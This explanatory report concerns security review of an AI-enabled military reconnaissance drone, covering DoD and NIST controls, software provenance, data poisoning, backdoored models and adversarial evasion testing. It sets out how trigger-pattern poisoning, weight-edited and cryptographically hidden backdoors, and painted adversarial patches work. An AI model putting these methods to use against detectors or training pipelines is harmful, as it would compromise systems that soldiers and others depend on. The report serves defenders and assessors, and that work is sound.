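An appendix to the guide links threats to controls. The Department of Defense drew the threats largely from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The painted truck is an evasion attack, which alters what the model senses so that it gives a wrong answer. It appears as threat 3.1.e in the table for deployed systems.

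That table lists 23 threats, from model theft to broken access control. The only mitigation it gives for them is a paragraph about securing the operating environment through measures such as configuration control, encryption, scanning and monitoring. A second table lists controls for the whole deployment stage. Nothing links a particular control to evasion, so the drone team has to work out which ones apply. Here are some plausible candidates from the second table, with what each would show.

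| Control | What an assessor could confirm on the drone | What happens with the painted truck |
|---|---|---|
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | No installed software matches a serious CVE entry | The pattern has no entry |
| SI-10, input validation | The image code rejects files of the wrong size or format | The picture has the right size and format |
| SI-15, output filtering | The drone sends only properly formed reports | There is no report to filter |
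| CM-5, restrictions on changes | Only authorised staff can replace the weights | The weights are unchanged |
| SI-4, monitoring | Unusual logins and traffic set off an alert | Nobody logs in and the traffic is normal |

The drone could pass all five controls and still fly over the painted truck without recognizing it. The controls are worth having, since without them an attacker could simply swap the weights file instead of painting the truck. But each one concerns access to the system or the form of its data, so none would catch this attack. The image is genuine, and the software processes it as intended.

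An assessor who wanted to stretch one of these controls to cover the attack would probably choose input validation. A refinement of it, SI-10(3), covers predictable behaviour when invalid input arrives, and the assessor might count a deceptive image as invalid. But the drone would then need to recognise deceptive images, which is about as hard as detecting the trucks in the first place.

Evasion would fit more naturally under penetration testing, in which people try to break in. The guide lists penetration testing for development but not for deployed systems, and the threats beside the development list are poisoned training data, unauthorised access, bad configuration and data theft, not evasion. Elsewhere in the guide, the Department rightly writes that AI needs testing in a realistic contested environment to make sure that threats are under control, but it gives no number of trials and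 no acceptable success rate for the attacker. The drone team therefore has to add its own requirement to paint some vehicles, fly over them and compare the detection rate with the rate for the same vehicles unpainted.

The length of the lists may make the omission of evasion harder to notice. For model development, the guide includes all 33 numbered refinements of a single control on engineering principles. It also includes entries on privacy notices, session logouts and consent, although consent has little relevance to a reconnaissance drone. A team that works through such a list will have done a lot of security work and could naturally assume that it had covered evasion.

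### NIST's overlays and the 2026 act

NIST has been working on something similar for civilian agencies. Its August 2025 concept paper, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, proposes overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. An overlay is an adjusted selection of controls from NIST's general catalogue.

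The drone's detector belongs under predictive AI, because it turns an image into a score. A separate overlay for predictive AI has an advantage over the guide, which organises its controls by life-cycle stage and gives a detector and a chatbot the same list. NIST can leave out controls that make no sense for a detector and say more about those that do. The military's controls come from the same catalogue, so a program could borrow NIST's selection with little adaptation. Doing so would be voluntary, because NIST's standards do not bind national security systems. An overlay is still a selection of controls, however, and it would also miss the detector's weakness to the painted truck unless it required a measured rate of evasion.

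Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Department to adopt a Department-wide policy on the security of AI systems within 180 days, a deadline that fell in mid-June 2026. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the AI that the Department acquires, with requirements that it can pass on to suppliers through contracts. The policy could make parts of the Tailoring Guide, which is advisory, mandatory, and the contract terms would give the drone's program office a firmer basis for demanding training records.

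CSIAC had recorded no such policy by 3 August 2026. That is weak evidence that the Department missed its deadline, because a policy can exist for some time before an outside list includes it. But for someone reviewing a drone in autumn 2026, the guide is still the most specific document to work from.

### The memo on the Army's command network

An internal Army memo from 2025 gives a rare view of how an authorizing official works. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025), dated 18 July, names a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype. The contract was worth $100 million, Stone reports, and Anduril's partners included the software companies Palantir and Microsoft.

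Seven weeks later, on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli signed an assessment of the platform. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's Chief Information Officer and the authorizing official for the prototype. Chiulli found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Stone quotes Chiulli's finding that the Army "cannot control who sees what". The Army also could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the prototype as a very high risk because an adversary was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

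The memo also contained results from security reviews of applications that other companies had supplied for the platform. According to press reports in October 2025, one application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Scanners raise many false alarms, so 200 unassessed findings might include five real problems or thirty. Either way, the applications were on the platform before anyone had finished checking them.

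According to Reuters, Anduril called the report "an outdated snapshot", and a Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. Its Chief Information Officer, Leonel Garciga, said that the Army had resolved most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, which is a weak source because it is an automated summary of the coverage.

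Palantir's reply and the memo can both be accurate. The reported counts concern applications from other suppliers, and a platform that lets every user see everything and keeps no record of what anyone does may contain no flaw that a vulnerability scanner would detect. Missing access rules and logs have no CVE identifier. An assessor finds them by working through the controls, so the much-criticised checklist worked in this case. The U.S. Army had also told authorizing officials, in its *Army Information Systems Software Assurance Policy* (2025), to take software security into account, and Chiulli evidently did.

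The findings reported in the press were ordinary software failures of the kind the framework was built to catch, and none concerned a machine-learned component. The memo does not address how well the same procedure would work for a detector that someone has learned to fool.

The assessment did not stop the program. Reuters reported that Anduril was soon advertising 26 live artillery missions that soldiers had fired with the system at Fort Carson, Colorado. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an article on the large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, describes the platform as "ready to scale". It can be reasonable to continue a controlled trial of a prototype while engineers repair the faults, because the authorizing official knows who is using it and can switch it off. Both are much harder once units across the Army have the equipment, so a release reviewer has good reason to ask for the assessment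 itself and to check that someone has retested each repair.

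## Checking where the model and its data came from

Chiulli objected to the command network partly because the Army could not verify that its software was secure, and outside companies had supplied many of its applications. The invented drone has the same problem, because its supplier downloaded some of the code and started from another company's neural network. An attacker may find it easier to alter one of these components than to break into a finished drone, because the supplier will then install the altered component on all 300 drones.

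### The record for ordinary software

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, including those that other components depend on. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, the Army can search its lists for every product that contains the library, instead of writing to each supplier.

The list does not show whether anyone tampered with the product while making it. During the build, programs turn source code into the file that runs on the machine. An attacker who controls the build computer can add something that appears nowhere in the source. Build provenance is a record of the source code that went into the build, the tools that processed it and the file that came out.

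Engineers identify a file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and with modern methods nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key. The Army recomputes the hash from the file it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the file is the one the supplier signed.

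Paragraph 3.5 of the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01 (September 2026) requires all software operating on the department's networks and systems to have machine-readable evidence of its components, build integrity and security. The list of components, called a bill of materials, must include third-party components and everything they depend on. Military organisations must also use an automated build process that produces provenance records and signed statements about who has handled the software. People making risk decisions, including authorizations to operate, must consider this evidence.

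Under the same paragraph, organisations choosing an outside component have to consider who will support it, how its developers deal with vulnerabilities and whether a foreign adversary could influence them. For open-source software, they also have to find out who may change the code, since a project run by an established foundation carries different risks from one run by a single volunteer.

Organisations can apply for exceptions, and the Instruction does not cover software developed with research or prototype money until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. This could matter for a detector that begins as a research project, because a team that had no duty to keep records of its training images in 2024 may be unable to reconstruct those records in 2027.

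### The files and data behind a detector

An ordinary bill of materials for the drone might list the neural network library, the radio software and a file called "detector" with its hash. The list would be accurate but would leave out most of what determined the detector's behaviour. A fuller record would look something like this.

| Item | What the supplier should record | What a reviewer could then check |
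|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, version, download source, hash, and what is known of its training data | Whether the supplier started from the genuine release or an altered copy |
| Weights files | Hashes before and after the training on aerial images, and after pruning | Whether the drones carry the file that the testers examined |
| Training images | Origin, date and hash of each batch | Whether outsiders could have altered any of the sources |
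| Labels | Who labelled the images, with what instructions, and any later changes | Who had the opportunity to mislabel them |
| Test images | Origin, hashes and the date the supplier set them apart | Whether copies of them also appear in the training set |
| Training code | Version, settings, hardware and the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices | Whether another team can repeat the training |

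An independent team can check a build of ordinary software by repeating it. If the team compiles the same source code and gets a file with the same hash, the original build computer added nothing. The Department of War lists support for these reproducible builds among the things to look for in third-party software.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. It starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, and graphics processors can add up the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last decimal places. These differences grow as training continues. A second team could follow the supplier's record and still get a file with a different hash. It would then have to compare how the two detectors behave, which is far less conclusive. Engineers can often force an exact repetition by fixing the seed, the software versions and the hardware, although this usually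 slows training. They need to plan for this before training starts.

A complete record with valid signatures proves that the file on the drone is the one the Army approved. It also shows how the supplier made the file, as long as the people who signed the record were honest and well informed. It does not prove that the detector works properly, because a supplier can unknowingly train on altered images and sign a result whose hashes all match.

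### Whether the Instruction requires a record of the installed model

Paragraph 3.6.f of the Instruction appears to require much of this record. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software" and include that record in the evidence package, much like a bill of materials.

The paragraph is in a section called "AI in Software Development", which is largely about programmers who use AI tools. If an AI assistant wrote part of the drone's battery indicator, the supplier has to record which assistant it was. But the detector finds vehicles and does not generate or test software, so on a plain reading the paragraph does not apply to it.

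A program office could argue for a broader reading. The stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable, and the detector fits that description well. The nearby paragraph 3.6.e also sets duties for AI in operation. The office could also argue that the weights are software, which would make the aerial images a dataset used to generate software and the base model a model used to generate it.

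The glossary gives this argument only limited support. The Department of War defines software as programs made up of instructions, rules, routines or statements, together with material such as source code, algorithms and formulas from which someone could produce the program. Weights are numbers that a program's instructions use. They might count as related material, but the definitions of software, "covered software" and a bill of materials don't mention weights or training data.

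The plain reading is probably correct, and a supplier who wants to keep its data private will prefer it. Oddly, it requires the supplier to document the AI that helped with the battery indicator but not the AI that identifies tanks. The hash of the weights file will probably be in the paragraph 3.5 evidence anyway, since the supplier packages the file with the software. The history of the images is more likely to be missing. The Tailoring Guide calls for it but is only advisory, so the program office should require this record in the contract and the Materiel Release Agreement.

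### The Army's abandoned AI bill of materials

The Army once considered asking every AI supplier for an AI bill of materials. Young Bang, then the second most senior official in the Army's acquisition office, raised the idea with companies at a meeting in Philadelphia, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials*. Bang wanted to know which data sets a company had used and what it had tested, to reduce the risk of poisoned data and hidden triggers. The companies worried about revealing their trade secrets. Bang said the Army did not want those, but conceded that, depending on what it requested, it might hold enough information to reconstruct a company's algorithm.

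About a year later the Army dropped the plan. Breaking Defense reported that the Army would instead ask for a much less detailed "summary card", which Bang compared to a baseball card with statistics about the algorithm. Such a card may help a buyer compare products, but the buyer can learn little from performance statistics about where a model came from, which was the original concern.

As a possible compromise, the supplier could keep the images, let an inspector examine them on its premises, and give the Army only their hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the images. If the drones later failed, investigators could use the hashes to check that the supplier was showing them the original images. Some companies would still object, because even a list of data sources can be commercially sensitive.

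The Army was also setting up Project Linchpin, a secure environment for testing and retraining models from industry. Bang argued that it is easier to keep poisoned data out of an environment the Army controls. If the Army trained the drone's detector on aerial images there, it would have its own records of that training. The base model would still come from outside, so the Army would not have its own records of how that model was first trained.

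In March 2026 the Armaments Center was still seeking research on how to identify poisoned data and certify data sets, according to Military Aerospace's *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). The center also wanted a new standard for accepting AI systems when nobody can trace a requirement through the source code to a function.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and malicious files

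Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained component misbehaves. It can make the component less accurate or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose someone adds aerial photographs of trucks with an orange square on the roof to the drone's training set and labels them as containing no vehicle. The network learns to find trucks but to ignore any with an orange square. The enemy has then chosen the pattern before the Army buys the drone, whereas evasion requires searching for a pattern that the detector happens to miss.

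Poisoned images can look normal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which every label is correct and the changes to the images are hard to see. In other attacks, the trigger is an ordinary feature such as a red car, so the attacker changes some labels and leaves the images alone. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

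An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them without touching any data. For example, the attacker could download a popular model from a public website, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. The drone's supplier could catch this by comparing the model's hash with that of the genuine release. A backdoor in the genuine release would pass this check, and training the network further on aerial images might not remove it. Reese and colleagues cite early experiments with traffic signs in which a backdoor survived retraining for a new task.

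Opening a model file can also compromise the computer, as with the PyTorch flaw in the CVE catalogue, because some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. The supplier can guard against this with ordinary security measures, such as choosing a format that stores only numbers, scanning the file and opening it first on an isolated machine. These measures don't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of numbers that look like any others.

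### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as its training data grows. Large data sets are therefore less safe than they would be if an attacker had to control a fixed share of them, such as 1%. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each combination three times with different random seeds. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally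 without it.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues trained existing models further. In a separate test, they used a trigger that switched the output from English to German. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

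Making a language model write gibberish is a much simpler goal than hiding trucks from a detector, and the figure of 250 may not carry over to images at all. But a reviewer should not be reassured just because any poisoned share would be tiny. Suppose the drone's base model learned from a million photographs, of which 250 were poisoned, and a reviewer inspects 1,000 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned photograph is

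$$1-(1-0.00025)^{1000} \approx 22\%$$

With ten million photographs, the chance that the reviewer comes across a poisoned one drops to about 2.5%. The reviewer would also have to recognise it as poisoned. Records of where the photographs came from make the search more manageable. If 50,000 of them came from a website that anyone can edit, the reviewer can start with those.

### Why the test score does not reveal a backdoor

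Ordinary test images will not set off the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. It might seem that learning the extra behaviour would at least cost the network some accuracy. Perhaps it does, but the loss can be too small to notice. Suppose the detector is right on 95% of 10,000 test images. If these are a random sample of the images it will meet, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is roughly

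$$0.95 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.95 \pm 0.004$$

If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its measured accuracy can ordinarily vary by about 0.4 percentage points either way, from 94.6% to 95.4%, depending on the set of test images. If a backdoor lowered the true accuracy to 94.7%, the change would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

Narrowing the interval to 0.1 points either way would take more than 180,000 images. Even then, the reviewer would not know what the detector would have scored without the backdoor. (Testing a clean version on the same images would allow a sharper comparison, but a reviewer who had a version known to be clean would simply issue that one.)

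### Searching a finished model for backdoors

The TrojAI teams looked for backdoors in the models themselves. The program began in 2020, and its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models' tasks included classifying images, detecting objects, processing text and spotting malicious software. Competing teams wrote detection programs, and NIST ran them on models withheld from the teams.

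Reese and colleagues report that two methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the analyst has similar models to compare it with. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew larger.

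The main score was the chance that a detection program would rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a round on language models, the best programs from four teams scored 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When testers then ran the same programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a very small sample, and weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering. But an attacker may be content with an unreliable trigger, since an orange square that hid even half the trucks in a column would be worth painting.

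The detection programs also tended to overfit to the models they had trained on, and a method for images often failed on text. False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models pick up accidental shortcuts from their data. For example, a network that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a reviewer would want to know about it.

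Half the models in the TrojAI tests had backdoors, presumably a far higher share than among the models that suppliers offer the Army. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have backdoors, and a detection program catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the clean models. It will flag 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones. An alarm would then justify investigating a model but not rejecting it, and the investigators would need the training records.

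Engineers cannot yet reliably remove a backdoor from a model. In one TrojAI round on image classifiers, the best method that a team from the research institute SRI reported left the trigger working about 7% of the time and the classifiers 96% accurate on normal images. The team developed the method using 288 other networks, and knew which of them had backdoors. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. If there were serious reason to suspect the drone's base model, starting again from another one would probably be safer.

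### Backdoors that no search can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly and make the model give the wrong answer. The researchers prove two theorems, for clients with different kinds of access.

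The black-box theorem applies to any model whose client can feed it inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside. The construction relies on digital signatures, the same technique that protects software files. The altered model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A client without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ, because that would mean forging a signature, so more testing of the same kind would not help. The guarantee does not extend to a client who can examine the network itself, which is a strong reason for the Army to insist on receiving the weights.

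The white-box theorem covers a client who has both the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of model, one using a method called random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random features. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

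The drone's detector has many layers, so the white-box theorem does not apply to it, though its backdoors may still be hard to find. The black-box theorem would apply if the supplier delivered a sealed unit, but the signature attack is probably impractical through a camera, because the signature would have to survive haze, the lens and image compression almost bit for bit. A cruder backdoor triggered by an orange square does not need that precision, so it is the more realistic danger for the drone. The black-box theorem is more worrying for a model that reads digital messages.

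Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that the company could prove it chose them fairly. The record for a learned component should therefore include the seed and who chose it. Either approach works best when the company only provides computing power. The drone's supplier also decides how to train the detector, which Goldwasser and colleagues describe as a considerably harder case and leave for future work.

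Attackers who can only poison data are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if training on labelled examples can teach a network the rule for a trigger, a defender can learn the rule in the same way. The defender needs to know the training procedure and have as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some with the trigger and some without. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted this reconstruction. The proof does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or by editing the weights, so it is consistent with the earlier theorems.

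A reviewer may detect a backdoor before release but be unable to reconstruct its trigger, because there are no examples of the trigger to learn from yet. Those examples would come after release, from trucks that the drones repeatedly missed. Engineers could then work out what those trucks had in common and search the training images for it, if the supplier still had the images. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep the data, the training code and the random seed for as long as any of the 300 drones is in service.

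## Testing the system and its learned component against attack

Training records and backdoor searches help a reviewer judge how the supplier made the drone and whether anyone tampered with it. Testers have to attack the drone to learn how well it would withstand an enemy.

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.103, 2026) has governed such tests during development since 25 February 2026. Programs must test before every decision on an authorization to operate and give the authorizing official all current results. Both the supplier and the government must test, even in an urgent program, so the drone team can't skip either kind of testing to meet its nine-month schedule.

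### From a risk assessment to an imitation enemy

Testing starts with a mission-based cyber risk assessment, in which a working group ranks possible attacks by the harm they would do to the unit's task. This ranking can differ greatly from one based on a vulnerability scanner's severity scores. For example, a severe flaw in the program that replays old flights may never affect a battle.

The group collects the system's design, intelligence about likely attackers, known vulnerabilities and earlier test results. Operators, design engineers and people playing the attackers and defenders then go through a mission as a war game. They trace each attack path, the steps that would take an attacker from a first foothold to an important function, and recommend what to test.

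The drone's mission might be to watch a road ahead of the brigade for an hour. The person playing the enemy could propose jamming the radio, sending false reports in a drone's name, or loading altered weights from the laptop that updates the drones. An engineer would explain which of these the design allows. An operator might point out that soldiers would notice a dead radio within a minute but could fire artillery at a falsely reported position. The group would then put message authentication near the top of its list. According to the manual, the assessment should "inform, and not limit" the tests, which is sensible because the players can only propose attacks they have thought of.

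Cooperative tests usually come first. The developers give the testers the design, source code and manuals. The testers find as many weaknesses as they can, the developers fix them, and the testers try again. This finds a lot of flaws for the money, but it shows little about whether the brigade would notice an attack.

In adversarial tests, testers imitate a real enemy's methods and try to disrupt the mission, while operators and defenders try to stop them. The testers assess whether the system can prevent the loss of an important function, detect such a loss and recover in time. For the drone, they might time how long the command post keeps trusting the false positions it sends. Testers sometimes combine the two approaches in one exercise, called purple team testing, and then have to keep the friendly and hostile activities from interfering with each other.

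Test time is short, so the testers may also use a *white card*, which lets them skip a step. A team that cannot break the radio's encryption might receive access anyway, to find out what an enemy could do once inside. The testers have to record this in their report, because a success that relied on a white card does not show that an enemy could get in.

The manual requires testers to be independent of the developers, and it does not allow a test plan to leave out a component because everyone knows it will fail. But it sets no general pass mark. Testers measure the system against the program's own cyber requirements, so vague requirements make it hard for them to fail a system.

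### What testers have found in weapon systems

The best-known public account, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), is now dated. For it, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed test reports from 2012 to 2017. Testers had routinely found mission-threatening vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one case, two testers took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Another program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in its previous assessment.

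The GAO also described operators who did not suspect an attack when testers made the system reboot, because unexplained crashes were normal. Similarly, soldiers used to a drone whose detector misses one truck in twenty will not suspect an attack when it misses another.

The Department's operational test office, DOT&E, reached a similar conclusion in its report for fiscal year 2017. According to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*, the office found that some network defences had improved, but that networks and weapon systems remained vulnerable and flaws in software patching persisted. Many of these systems have changed since, so neither report is good evidence of how common such flaws are today.

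For fiscal year 2025, DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations, could continue its mission under cyber attack. DOT&E called for regularly scheduled tests and investment in the infrastructure for them. The architecture is not a weapon that soldiers carry, but Cyber Command knows more about cyber attacks than almost any other part of the military, and a small drone program would probably find it harder to arrange enough tests.

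Release reviewers may have fewer independent findings to read in future. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes a GAO report from June, which found that staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" at DOT&E. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out plans to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between the supplier's tests, developmental tests and operational tests. Testing earlier makes flaws cheaper to fix, and sharing data avoids repetition. But if the same few people design all the tests, every test may omit the same attack without anyone noticing. A release reviewer should therefore check who chose the attacks before being reassured by a short list of findings.

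### Evasion needs no intrusion

Conventional cyber testers look for a way into the system, but an enemy can mislead its learned component without getting in, for example by painting a truck to change what the camera sees.

A team that follows Manual 5000.103 closely could miss an evasion attack like the painted truck. The manual defines a cyberspace threat by its route, such as unauthorised access, modification of information or denial of service, and the painted truck involves none of these. The AI row in a table of things to examine lists poisoned data, theft of the model, and "altered analytics and other attacks". A careful team could read evasion into "other attacks", but only if it had already thought of evasion. The working group has to include AI specialists only "as appropriate".

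Paragraph 3.4 of Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), explicitly requires survivability tests of AI-enabled systems to include evasion, data poisoning, interrogation and extraction attacks. The manual applies mainly to systems that learned from labelled examples, like the drone's detector, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on developmental tests of autonomous systems also lists adversarial testing among its methods.

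This requirement may still not apply to the drone, because it is in the part of the manual on live fire testing. The law requires that testing mainly for major systems and munitions, and 300 small drones may not qualify. The manual also defines some of the attacks imprecisely. Its glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which describes a normal use of AI rather than the theft of a model. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would re-examine and overhaul the test manuals, so a program office should check which version applies. The safest course is to put evasion tests in the Materiel Release Agreement, whatever the manuals require.

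Evasion can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, someone changes the numbers in the image after the camera has taken it. The changes can be too small for a person to see, because a network's score depends on a great many numbers and small effects add up. For a small change $\delta$, the score of image $x$ becomes approximately

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the score to the $i$-th number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Let each lie between 0 and 1, with a sensitivity of 0.001 in size. If every number shifts by 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, and every shift pushes the score down, the total drop is about 0.59. A score of 0.90 for "vehicle" would fall to 0.31. (The approximation gets worse as the change grows, but it explains why invisible changes can have a large effect.)

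An enemy who could alter the drone's images in flight would already be inside its computer and could delete the report instead. Digital attacks are therefore mostly an easy way for testers to look for weaknesses. In a physical attack, the enemy changes the truck or its surroundings. Paint can't shift every pixel by one step, so the change has to be strong, confined to part of the scene, and effective from different angles and in different light. Physical attacks can also make the detector report a vehicle where there is none, just as dummy tanks have long fooled human observers.

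### Counting an attack's successes

Two measures are common. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. For an attack that hides vehicles, this is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles found without the pattern but missed with it}}{\text{vehicles found without the pattern}}$$

Accuracy under attack is the share of all answers that are correct during the attack. If every test image contains a vehicle, this accuracy equals the detection rate.

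Suppose a drone finds 95 of 100 plain trucks in a test. When testers add the pattern to the trucks, the drone finds 40 of those 95 and none of the other five. Accuracy under attack is 40%, and the attack success rate is 55/95, or 58%. Dividing all 60 missed trucks by 100 would give 60%, but that includes five trucks the drone missed even without the pattern. The difference is small here, but it would be large for a detector that finds only half the plain trucks.

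The testers also need a control, such as a sheet of the same size with random colours, because covering part of a truck with almost anything makes it harder to recognise. If the drone still finds 85 trucks with the random sheet but 40 with the pattern, the detector has a weakness specific to the pattern. If it finds about 40 in both cases, the enemy could get the same effect with an ordinary tarpaulin, which is arguably a worse weakness.

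The results also depend on whether testers count images or flights. A drone may photograph the same truck twenty times in one pass. If a pattern hides the truck in 72.5% of images and the results were independent, the chance of hiding it in all twenty would be $0.725^{20}$, or about 0.2%. The true chance is higher, perhaps much higher, because successive images are very similar. How much one detection helps depends on the ordinary code around the network. If the code reports a truck after a single detection, the enemy has to hide it in every image, but if the code waits for ten detections in a row to reduce false alarms, the enemy's task is much easier.

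### From edited images to real roads

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tested whether patterns could hide military aircraft from an automated detector. They digitally added the patterns to overhead images of aircraft and varied the patterns' size, number and position. A pattern that covered only a small part of an aircraft could stop the detector from finding the aircraft. The edited images always showed the patterns in the intended colours, and the researchers did not test a real painted aircraft photographed through haze, where the colours could differ.

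In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) placed patterns on or near cars and photographed them from above. The patterns significantly reduced the detector's performance, although lighting, weather, season and distance make such an attack harder. This is among the published experiments closest to the painted truck, but the targets were civilian cars, and nobody was trying to move them, hide them under trees or cover them in mud.

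*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, measured how much less effective attacks were outdoors than in the laboratory. The researchers put altered posters and stickers on stop signs and filmed them. YOLO v2, then a leading detector, missed the signs in over 85% of the video frames in the laboratory. Outdoors, it missed them in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The researchers also tested the poster on Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not designed it for. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

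So an attack on an unfamiliar detector may look as strong as ever in the laboratory and lose half its strength outside. These percentages don't carry over to the drone, because a stop sign is flat, has a standard design and appears at close range. But attacks are probably weaker outside the laboratory in other cases too. Distance alone weakens an attack. If one pixel of the drone's image covers four centimetres of ground from 150 metres up, any detail in the paint finer than that blurs together.

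The rest of the system can weaken an attack further. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested representative attacks on stop signs against a complete driving system, rather than a detector alone, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). None made the vehicle break a traffic rule. The researchers then designed an attack with the whole system in mind, which raised the rate of violations by around 70%. This suggests the earlier attacks failed partly because of how they were designed.

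Tests on commercial cars also gave mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues found that published attacks could succeed 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular car, but succeeded much less often across the cars than the literature suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars' recognition systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker has to hide it during the whole approach. The drone's software could keep trucks in memory in a similar way, but then a dummy truck that fooled the detector once would also stay on the command post's map.

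These difficulties suggest that a laboratory figure often overstates what an attack achieves in the field, but they are not enough reason to release the drone. The size of the difference depends on the detector, the camera, the surrounding code and the attacker's skill, so the program has to measure it for its own drone.

### DARPA's attempt to build a red team

The military has few people who can do this testing well. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, quotes its program manager Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, as saying that no well-developed capability exists to check for vulnerabilities in AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use. Bastian runs Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which aims to create a model AI red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team would work on autonomous air and ground systems that DARPA expected,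 in early 2025, to reach users within one to three years, according to CDO Magazine's *DARPA Announces SABER Program to Evaluate AI Battle Systems* (2025).

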